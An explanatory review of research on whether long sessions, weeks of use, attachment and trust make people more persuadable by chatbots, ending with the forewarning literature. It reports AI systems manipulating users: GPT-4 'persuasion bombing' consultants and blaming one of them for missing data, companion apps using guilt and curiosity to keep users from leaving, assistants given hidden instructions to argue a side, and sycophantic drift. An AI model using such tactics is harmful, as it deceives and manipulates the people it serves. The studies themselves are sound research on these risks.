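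People may also resist a chatbot without saying so. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them toward a harmful objective. One group used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The researchers sorted 1,927 messages from that group and found that 38.8% were cooperative and showed no resistance. When people did resist, they most often argued with the content. Yet this group's beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface. Many people evidently kept cooperating in conversation with a chatbot they had stopped believing. A transcript with few objections is therefore only weak evidence that someone's resistance is low.

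### What happens when people push back

Whether arguing with an AI is pointless depends on the AI. In ordinary use, chatbots often give way too easily, as they did in the climate tests by UNESCO and University College London. The people in Tomaino's pilot studies who thought an AI's position was fixed were wrong about many of the chatbots they might meet.

Jones and colleagues instructed the models in their experiments to defend an assigned answer. In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded, mostly when its assigned answer was false. GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth, never conceded in 702 conversations, while human persuaders conceded in 6.4% of theirs. When people initially disagreed with a model, it won them over 71% of the time if it kept to its position and 8% of the time if it conceded.

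Some models respond to a challenge by trying harder to persuade. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes their study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies to consultants who questioned its work.

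When a consultant first challenged it, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. In response to further questions, it used a wider mix of tactics, including showing its calculations, describing its errors as minor and writing about the task as something "we" were doing together. In one reply it apologised for the confusion, then suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

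This is a problem for people who rely on questioning a chatbot to protect themselves. A consultant who doubted one figure soon had several more to check, all from the same chatbot. Kellogg and her colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticise the first one's output.

Downes, a commentator on the research, objects that it used OpenAI's 2023 version of GPT-4 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to defend a reasonable recommendation. The consultants also chose when and how hard to push, so the study shows how GPT-4 replied to challenges but not how much those replies changed anyone's mind. Randazzo suggests that users may be persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, and a consultant who has only given up arguing may hand in the model's recommendation without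 believing it.

Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 were the only ones who tried to check the model's answers, fewer than a third did so, even though judging such recommendations is part of their job.

Jones and colleagues found that when the model's first message flattered the person, the odds of persuasion were about two and a half times as high, even after adjusting for how the person had opened the conversation. Appeals to authority were associated with failure, perhaps because the model used them most when people were already resisting. These are correlations, and only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show that it caused the difference.

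### A low start or a decline

These studies compare partners, labels or tactics, but none compares how much people argue at the beginning and end of a long session. They suggest that people often argue back little from the start, which is different from losing the ability or the will to argue as the hours pass. Experiments on distraction, which directly interfered with counterarguing, are more relevant to the concern about fatigue and mental load, but they did not involve chatbots.

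In the experiment with human and AI advisors, the difference appeared in the first conversation. When the advisor disagreed with the participant, the AI won 83% of the time and the human 50%. Participants did not yet know how reliable their advisor was and had not had time to tire. Some of the AI's advantage must have come from better arguments, since the human advisors were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question.

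Jones and colleagues also followed people through five conversations in a row, each lasting up to five minutes. In the second experiment, participants weren't told whether their answers were right, and the AI's success rate showed no systematic change from one conversation to the next. By the fifth conversation, an assistant that had argued for the wrong answer in the previous four was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (89% and 90%). Trust started high and fell only in experiments where people learned the correct answers and could see that the assistant had misled them.

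This is slight evidence against a quick decline in resistance, but the sessions were short and each conversation was about a new question. A success rate that starts so high also has little room to rise. A study of counterarguing would have the same problem. If the woman hardly ever contradicts the chatbot at nine, she can't object much less often by eleven, even if she has become much less careful.

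Resistance could also decline without fatigue. Someone who challenges a chatbot three times and gets a longer defence each time may conclude that arguing is useless and stop, as Tomaino's explanation predicts. Rest would not change that conclusion, but seeing the chatbot admit a mistake might. Nobody has tested whether people come to this conclusion during a session.

If people argue less with an AI because its mind seems fixed, they might argue more with a companion chatbot that seems to have moods and change its opinions. But people often let a friend's doubtful claim pass to avoid a quarrel. The supposed human in Tomaino and Jung's research was a stranger, so their results cannot show which tendency would be stronger after months of friendly conversation.

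## Whether longer sessions are more persuasive

If long conversations weaken resistance, an attempt to influence someone should work better late in a session than early. A fair test requires randomly assigning how long people talk before the attempt. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) randomly assigned 1,160 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. About half received a neutral farewell. The rest received a reply meant to make them curious: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

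People who received the bait stayed much longer, sent more messages and wrote more words than people who got the neutral farewell. The effect did not differ significantly between people who had chatted for 5 minutes and those who had chatted for 15 (p = .978 for time spent and .861 for messages sent).

The experiment was fairly precise, so its high p-value doesn't just mean that it was too small. Its statistics imply that the ten extra minutes increased or decreased the bait's effect on time spent by at most about a quarter.

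The experiment measured whether people stayed in the chat, not whether they believed what the chatbot told them. If the woman says good night at eleven and the chatbot replies that it has one more thing to tell her, she may well stay to hear it, but she could still reject what it says about melatonin.

One would also not expect curiosity to depend on a long conversation, since an unfinished thought can make someone curious without any rapport or fatigue. On a 100-point scale, people who got the bait rated their curiosity at 68 after either length of chat, compared with 50 to 52 for people who got the neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that much longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen other tactics, particularly those that rely on guilt. Fifteen minutes of small talk is also unlikely to tire anyone, so the result does little to rule out an effect of fatigue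 after two hours.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

In an audit of six popular companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies to the goodbye by hand. In five of the apps, 37% of replies on average were emotionally manipulative. The rates ran from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. These conversations were short, so the manipulation did not require a long session.

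Two more experiments compared the tactics. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In the other, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and a reply, then rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
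| Hint of something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretence of physically holding the user back | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the chatbot | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Some of the extra messages came from people who were still resisting. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the manipulative messages, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Some were just being polite, others were annoyed, and one asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. Time spent in a conversation is therefore a poor measure of how far resistance has weakened.

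By contrast, when the reply hinted at something more to say, everyone whose conversation the researchers read expressed curiosity, and only 4% reacted negatively. People who read the exchange recognised this reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, but it did not make them more inclined to quit.

Long conversations could still expose people to more of these tactics. In logs from three chatbots, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, but the share passed 50% among the longest ones. Heavy users may therefore encounter manipulative farewells more often, even if each one is no more effective on them than on other users. The tactics also lengthen sessions, so a long session can be a result of influence as well as a possible cause of it.

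### More turns and more words

Experiments on belief have mostly compared a conversation with a single message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against Americans' views on immigration (1,862 people) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). Some participants read one message, while others had a six-turn exchange with the model. Both formats moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither was clearly more persuasive, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points.

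In a second kind of six-turn exchange, GPT-4 used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing instead of supplying new ones. This version was often the least persuasive of all, though it should have done well if conversation persuaded people mainly by getting them to think and talk about an issue.

Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found conversation clearly more persuasive than a single message. The amount of material may explain the difference. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument each participant received, the summaries were similar across formats. Their six-turn conversations spread a similar case over several messages, whereas Hackenburg's longer British conversations had room for more arguments. Argyle's conversations lasted a few minutes at most, and the team cautions that longer ones might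 give different results.

Longer replies are not always more persuasive, however. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. In one version, the researchers told it to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. That cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and the number of claims from 26 to 18. Belief in the conspiracy still fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the longer replies, though the difference could have been due to chance. The effect was much weaker when the researchers told the AI to do without evidence and reasoned argument. Some evidence seems to be necessary, but adding more may make little difference.

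Pooled studies have not settled whether conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference between interactive and one-message formats (p = .525). But those results measure the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, which would not change if conversation helped both equally. The analysis could therefore miss a benefit of conversation.

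When Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for the subject and the AI model, interactive formats scored about half a standard deviation higher. That analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, so it may reflect quirks of those studies, and the researchers warn against relying on it.

#### An influence on values without any persuasion

A chatbot may also influence people without arguing for anything, and the amount of text has had no detectable effect here either. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Participants either discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed AI-written summary of it. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend anything.

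After talking with a chatbot, people gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones. They moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further on a six-point scale than people who had read the summary, mainly because they rated values such as achievement and power more highly. The shift had disappeared by the time they finished the next dilemma, which they handled without AI.

The number of words people received did not predict how far their values shifted, and Claude had no detectably larger effect than Gemini, even though its first replies were more than twice as long. But the test was weak, because the smallest relationship it could reliably detect, about 0.1 points per 100 words, would add up to the whole shift over 400 words. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so Rahman and colleagues cannot tell whether talking or the extra time made the difference.

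### When people change their minds

Another approach is to track when people change their stance during a conversation. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, assigned each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a statement and reflected on it. The others debated GPT-4o, which took the opposite side, for at least ten minutes and five messages. A second model then compared each person's successive messages and labelled any change of stance.

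The share of turns in the debates that contained a change of stance fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each turn, and most people's positions were fixed from turn 21 onward. This looks like evidence that people become harder to persuade, or at least that late arguments have little effect.

However, in a random sample of the debates, people averaged fewer than ten such turns, so the pattern after turn 21 comes from an unusually persistent minority. The debates were also not very persuasive overall. By the end, people who had debated GPT-4o had not changed their opinions detectably more than people who had only read a statement.

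GPT-4o's position shifted much more than people's positions did. On a five-point scale, it moved by an average of 1.2 points, or 1.5 when GPT-4o had personal information about the user, mostly toward the user's side. This is what one would expect if chatbots come to agree with their users. It also complicates the turn-by-turn result. By the later turns, GPT-4o had given up much of the position it was supposed to defend, so people may have stopped changing their minds because it had largely stopped challenging them.

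Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, measured beliefs directly by asking people to rate their agreement with a claim after every message from GPT-5. Most conversations had four turns. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped by pattern, 44 barely changed their answers. The other 40 shifted substantially early on, then moved partway back.

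The partial return is hard to reconcile with the idea that each further turn wears people down, at least over a few minutes. An experimenter who stopped these conversations early could also have recorded a larger effect than one who let them finish. But having to state a number after every message may have made people hesitate to contradict their previous number, which would make later changes smaller than in an ordinary chat.

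### Why turn counts mislead

When participants choose how long to talk, the length of a conversation reflects how it is going. People could leave early in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so those who stayed for ten turns probably differed from those who left after two in how interested they were in politics, how much they liked the chatbot and how open they were to its arguments.

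Suppose a chatbot's second message does all the persuading. The people it persuades enjoy the conversation and continue for ten turns, while the others leave after four. Comparing the two groups would make longer conversations seem more persuasive, even though nothing after the second message changed anyone's mind.

Long conversations can also misleadingly appear less persuasive than short ones if people who disagree strongly keep arguing, while those who agree after two turns have nothing left to discuss. This may have happened in Walter's immigration experiment.

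Following the same people from turn to turn does not solve the problem, because the people who are easiest to persuade tend to change their minds first. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people will never change their minds, and that each of the other 40 has a 30% chance of doing so in any given turn until they do. About 12 people will change their minds in the first turn, 3 in the fifth and fewer than 1 in the tenth, even though nobody has become harder to persuade.

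Now suppose that resistance falls by the tenth turn, so that each persuadable person's chance of being persuaded doubles to 60%. The expected number of changes in that turn is still about 1, because fewer than two persuadable people are left. Nobody would notice the difference in a real experiment. The decline that Jiang and colleagues observed could therefore occur whether people's resistance was rising, steady or falling.

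For the same reason, the woman's record with her chatbot would be hard to interpret. If she accepted six of its claims between nine and ten o'clock and only one between ten and eleven, she might have become more careful. She might also have already accepted everything she was inclined to believe, or the chatbot might have started repeating her own opinions to her.

### The longest sessions in the experiments

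The experiments that measured belief were mostly short. Even in the debater experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the typical conversation took only 14 minutes.

The longest session was in a small laboratory study by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people spent about 55 minutes rating how immoral various acts were, talking with chatbots and filling in questionnaires. They had eight separate five-minute conversations. In four, a chatbot secretly tried to change their rating of an act, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The other four were about harmless subjects, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

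The chatbot pushed people away from their starting position, toward the opposite end of a nine-point scale. When it argued for a stricter judgement, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. People found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk, which suggests they did not notice it was trying to persuade them.

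These results show that a five-minute conversation can be enough to change a moral judgement. The evidence that the change lasted is weaker. Extreme ratings tend to become more moderate when people answer the same question again, and by the two-week follow-up, high ratings had also fallen for acts that people had never discussed with a chatbot. The result for stricter judgements is based on only 26 people.

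If resistance weakens over most of an hour, the last persuasive conversation should have persuaded people more than the first. Teng and colleagues did not report that comparison. It could have hinted at the effect of session length, because the persuasive conversations were randomly ordered among the harmless ones, but with four persuasive conversations per person it would have been imprecise. Each conversation also covered a new subject, so the session was more like eight short chats than one long one.

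None of these experiments had people talk with a chatbot continuously for an hour or more. The longest conversation De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned lasted 15 minutes before the goodbye, compared with the two hours the woman has spent in hers by eleven o'clock.

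## Whether weeks of use make people easier to persuade

Suppose the woman with the melatonin had talked to her companion app for ten minutes every evening for three months, rather than for two hours tonight. The conversations would not have tired her, but the app would have had about ninety chances to mention the pill, and she might have come to like and trust it. The repeated arguments could gradually persuade her, or her attachment and trust could make her more willing to accept a new one.

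### Eight weeks of covert arguments

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best test of whether the effects of repeated arguments accumulate. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. New users could import a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do everyday tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip. Participants' average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

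In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For the first group, of 1,422 people, the assistant had a private instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the same assistant without the instruction. In the final survey, eight weeks later, the second group talked with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income, while the first and third groups chatted with it about autumn.

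Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is related to everyday subjects such as jobs and money.

Even so, the covert arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single overt conversation. If the covert arguments had added up, their effect should have grown over time, but in seven weekly surveys it was never distinguishable from zero and showed no clear upward trend. The surveys are a limited test of this, because in the early weeks most people had not yet seen any argument that could add to a later one.

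### Why the covert arguments did so little

After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Overall, the subject came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

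Dividing the average effect by the increase in exposure gives an estimate of the effect on the people the arguments reached. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. This is less than 60 because some mentions did not clearly argue that side.

effect on people reached = effect on the whole group ÷ increase in exposure = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

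If only 51% of people heard the argument, and the instruction could change minds only through those conversations, then an average shift of 0.034 across the whole group means that those who heard it shifted by about 0.07 on average. That is twice the group average but only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so the rarity of the arguments cannot fully explain the smaller effect. In terms of Zaller's model, people seldom received the message and seldom accepted it when they did.

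The arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Their effect seems to have faded quickly too. It was larger among people who had talked about something that gave the assistant an opening shortly before the final survey:

| Who | Shift toward the chatbot's side (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
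|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| People with an opening in the last seven days | 0.059 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| People with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| People who had the overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

These groups may differ in other ways, because people's own conversations determined who had a recent opening, and the intervals overlap. But if a mention loses much of its effect within a week, each new one mostly replaces the last, so months of mentions would achieve little more than the final few days of them. The effects of longer conversations seem to last longer. If the effect of the overt conversation about basic income faded at the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, four times the effect of eight weeks of covert mentions. Velez and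 colleagues planned a follow-up survey that would have measured this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

The researchers also checked whether people whose conversations gave the assistant more openings to raise basic income were more persuaded. To predict who would have more openings, they replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks and counted how often an assistant with the covert instruction would have raised the topic. The third of people with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

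This test could easily have missed a small effect of exposure. The covert group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations each and moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At that rate, one more conversation would add only about 0.03, too little for the test to detect. The test does make it very unlikely that each covert mention had an effect anywhere near as large as that of the overt conversation.

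Secrecy does not seem to have made the arguments weak. In a pilot during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, it had a secret instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the other half it gave both sides. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks. An assistant with a hidden agenda can therefore persuade people when the conversation is about the subject it is promoting. On that evidence, an evening spent discussing her sleep is more likely to sway the woman than three months of passing remarks about melatonin.

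### Trust in the platform, and signs that people noticed

If trust makes people easier to persuade, the covert arguments should have worked better on those who trusted the platform. People who trusted it before the arguments began moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = .38). With an average effect this small, even a real difference would be hard to detect. Trust was also not randomly assigned, so people who trusted the platform may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

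After weeks of use, people still noticed some sign of the persuasion. Compared with people whose assistant had no hidden instruction, the covert group agreed slightly more that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend. But their trust did not fall measurably, and they sent about as many messages. They may have been more alert than ordinary users because the consent form had told them that they might encounter persuasive information.

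Noticing an attempt at persuasion does not necessarily stop it from working. People recognised the overt chatbot's intent far more readily, but it still had ten times the effect on them.

The experiment is reassuring about a general assistant that slips a persuasive sentence or two into conversations about other things. It provides little evidence about companion chatbots, with which some people spend hours talking about themselves. It also did not test whether a familiar chatbot is more persuasive than an unfamiliar one when both argue openly, because the overt arguments came from a chatbot in the survey rather than the assistant people had used for twelve weeks.

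Familiarity is not necessary for persuasion. Before the platform opened, Velez and colleagues tested its two language models on people recruited online, who had never used it. One overt conversation about basic income shifted their views by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. Those shifts are larger than the 0.36 in the main experiment, but the samples differed too much for the comparison to show that familiarity makes people harder to persuade.

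### Four weekly debates with the same chatbot

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian project in which 770 adults each had four weekly conversations, always with the same model and on the same subject (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). They began by writing at least 50 words about their position, and the model looked for fallacies in it. On-screen cards encouraged them to ask for details, say what was wrong with a reply or ask whether the chatbot was sure. After ten turns they rated, from 1 to 100, how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

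A second paper, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, by Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), reports the results. People's ratings typically moved by only about 10 points from one week to the next. Those who began highly convinced of their arguments rarely became much less convinced. Yet many people gave fairly high ratings for how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

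The two ratings seem unlikely to both measure persuasion. One person in a published sample of the data was 100% convinced of their initial arguments but rated the change in their opinion at 50. People may say their opinion changed when they have learned something or become surer of what they already thought. Carrillo and colleagues treat the change rating as a person's sense of having been influenced, which seems right. That is a poor substitute for measuring the opinion itself before and after.

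Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of this sense of influence. Trust may make people easier to persuade, but the link could also arise because people who choose high numbers on one scale tend to choose them on another. Influence could also increase trust. The researchers measured trust before each conversation, so people who had found the previous week's debate convincing might have come back more trusting.

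Most of the explained variation in reported opinion change reflected lasting differences between people. The week, the subject, the model and the other measured factors explained about 17% of the total variation. Accounting for how much change each person usually reported raised this to 55%.

The project cannot show whether people became easier to persuade over the month. It had no comparison group, so any change from week to week could have come from answering the same questions repeatedly. Of the 2,644 people who registered, fewer than a third are in the final data, and those who stayed for four debates may be unusually patient or fond of arguing. The researchers also did not give the chatbots a position to defend. Many people who discussed climate change probably agreed with the chatbot from the start, which left little to persuade them of.

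### What happens to attachment

Companion chatbots could influence people through attachment. Users might accept a claim because they like the chatbot, or avoid disputing it for fear of spoiling the relationship. Weeks of use would first have to create that attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

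Researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They had found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 that produced relationship-seeking behavior toward the user. By strengthening or reversing this pattern, they created five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Half of the participants discussed personal matters and half debated British policy.

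People who talked with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when each week's conversations ended than people who talked with the colder versions, by 6 points out of 100. They also felt better understood, by 10 points. Moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. Over the month, sadness at parting grew by about 2 points a week in all groups, while the feeling of being understood declined by a similar amount. People at first found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the end of the month the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

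For 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, though they were not paid for the extra time. People in a separate group who had talked with it only once were much less likely to say goodbye.

These changes could affect the chatbot's influence in opposite ways. Its influence should fade with the novelty if people accept its claims because they enjoy its company, but grow if they accept them because they would miss it. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance, which is closer to influence, by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. Reliance was 9 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who debated policy, and the gap widened over the month. But personal conversations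 contain more advice that a person could act on.

One belief did change. After a month with the relationship-seeking versions, which expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, people were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious than people who had used the colder versions. A single conversation had no detectable effect. This difference may not mean that repetition makes a chatbot more persuasive, because people who had only one conversation answered the question about a month afterwards, by which time a small effect could have faded.

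Kirk and colleagues also measured persuasion. In the policy debates, the chatbot argued for one side and people rated their support before and after. Every week, participants also discussed moral dilemmas with it and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers left these results for a separate paper. The results could show whether the same people become easier to persuade between the first week and the fourth, and whether a warmer chatbot speeds this up. But strengthening the pattern that makes the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its average sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. If a warm version changed few minds, the reason might be that it gave in too easily.

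#### Daily use of ordinary chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Those who trusted it more also tended to become more dependent. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so longer use may have been a result of dependence rather than a cause. The four main outcomes were loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use, so the trial cannot show whether the more dependent users were easier to persuade.

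Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes. A related paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analyzed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average across ordinary users could easily miss effects on this small group.

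Attachment could also increase a chatbot's influence without lowering resistance. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. If the woman takes more of her questions to her app, it has more chances to influence her, even if she examines each answer as carefully as before.

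The sycophantic chatbot also made people more willing to act on its advice than the other two did, but this willingness did not grow over the three weeks. People's certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly. Only the feeling of being understood increased. Kirk and colleagues saw that feeling decline, perhaps because they asked about it once a week, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked after each conversation.

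### Trust and scrutiny

Trust can grow for good reasons. If a chatbot has given someone twenty answers that she could check, and all of them were right, she should be more willing to believe the next one. Accepting more claims than she did at first therefore doesn't show that her scrutiny has weakened. It has weakened only if she now also accepts claims she would once have recognised as bad.

Trust can make people easier to persuade, since they have less reason to check a source that has been reliable. But trust can also grow before a source has shown much reliability. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Over five days, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and became more willing to act on its advice. Willingness rose by about 0.3 points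 on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot knew nothing about them. Five days is a short time to find out whether advice about a friendship or a marriage was any good, so the growing confidence probably came more from pleasant conversations than from results.

Akbulut and colleagues ended with a task that comes close to separating trust from weakened scrutiny. They offered people money for listing physically possible uses for a paperclip, with a bonus if every use listed was valid. An assistant suggested uses, some of them impossible. People whose chatbot had remembered their earlier conversations accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot had no memory, but no more of the impossible ones. They seem to have trusted the assistant more while still judging its suggestions.

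The result is tentative. The difference in plausible suggestions came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple tests, and the bonus gave people a reason to check suggestions that they would not have in an ordinary chat. The researchers also gave the task only once, on the last day, so it cannot show whether people had become less careful in judging suggestions since the first day.

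The kind of trust may matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured persuasion in an experiment by the change in people's confidence in experts. A warm manner and replies tailored to the person's situation each made the assistant less persuasive when used alone. An assistant with both was no more persuasive than one with neither. People who considered the assistant competent were more persuaded, though this is a correlation. If it holds more widely, a companion that comes to seem knowledgeable would have more influence than one that only seems kind.

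A chatbot can seem knowledgeable without having shown that it is. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people kept trusting a misleading assistant until they could see the correct answers. The woman may have had three months of good conversations with the chatbot about her sister and her shifts and still have no evidence of what it knows about hormones.

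## Whether warnings and inoculation protect people during long conversations

If people drop their guard with a chatbot because it seems neutral or familiar, one remedy is to put them on guard beforehand. Psychologists have studied two ways of doing this since the early 1960s. Forewarning tells people that someone will try to persuade them, and inoculation shows them a weak version of the argument along with a refutation. Both have reduced persuasion in experiments. In 2026, several teams tested whether warnings protect people against persuasion by chatbots, but the conversations were short and began right after people read the warning.

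### How forewarning works

A forewarning can give people time to prepare. In 1977 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo told students to expect a message against their own view. When asked to write down their thoughts before it arrived, the students had already begun to argue with it. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, calculated that the message backfired, leaving these students about 0.75 standard deviations further from its position than students who had received neither the warning nor the message.

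Waiting a few minutes between a warning and a persuasive message helps people resist the message when they care about the subject. In three experiments, one of them Petty and Cacioppo's, a wait of 2 to 10 minutes increased resistance by 0.34 standard deviations. All three concerned plans that would have affected the participants, such as higher bus fares or a new exam. Wood and Quinn found that a wait did not reliably help across their wider set of experiments, which were mostly on less personal subjects, and concluded that it helps only people who have a reason to use the time.

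Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, told some people what position a speaker would take and others that the speaker intended to persuade them. The warning about the position worked only if people had a ten-minute wait before the message, but the warning about intent worked immediately. Perhaps people need time to think of arguments against a position but can become suspicious of a speaker right away.

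Across the 17 experiments that Wood and Quinn pooled, warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who received the same message without a warning. In six experiments that varied how much the subject affected people, a warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the subject affected them directly and by 0.01 when it did not. The larger figure is probably too high, because two of the six experiments, both by one team, found effects of more than two standard deviations with only 10 to 20 people per group. Still, a warning should help people like the woman with the melatonin, who has a stake in any claim about her own pill.

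Wood and Quinn think that a warning biases people toward looking for reasons to keep their view and reject the message. This resistance is not quite scrutiny, because someone looking only for flaws tends to miss the merits of a good argument.

Warnings can also move people toward a message's position before they receive it. The average shift across 20 experiments was 0.37 standard deviations, and it was larger when people expected an expert. Wood and Quinn suggest that people shift early to avoid the embarrassment of being persuaded later. The shift disappeared once the message arrived or the experimenter cancelled it, so it would normally do no harm. It might matter more if someone reads that chatbots are extremely persuasive and then chats with one for an hour before it argues with her, but this is a guess.

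### How inoculation works

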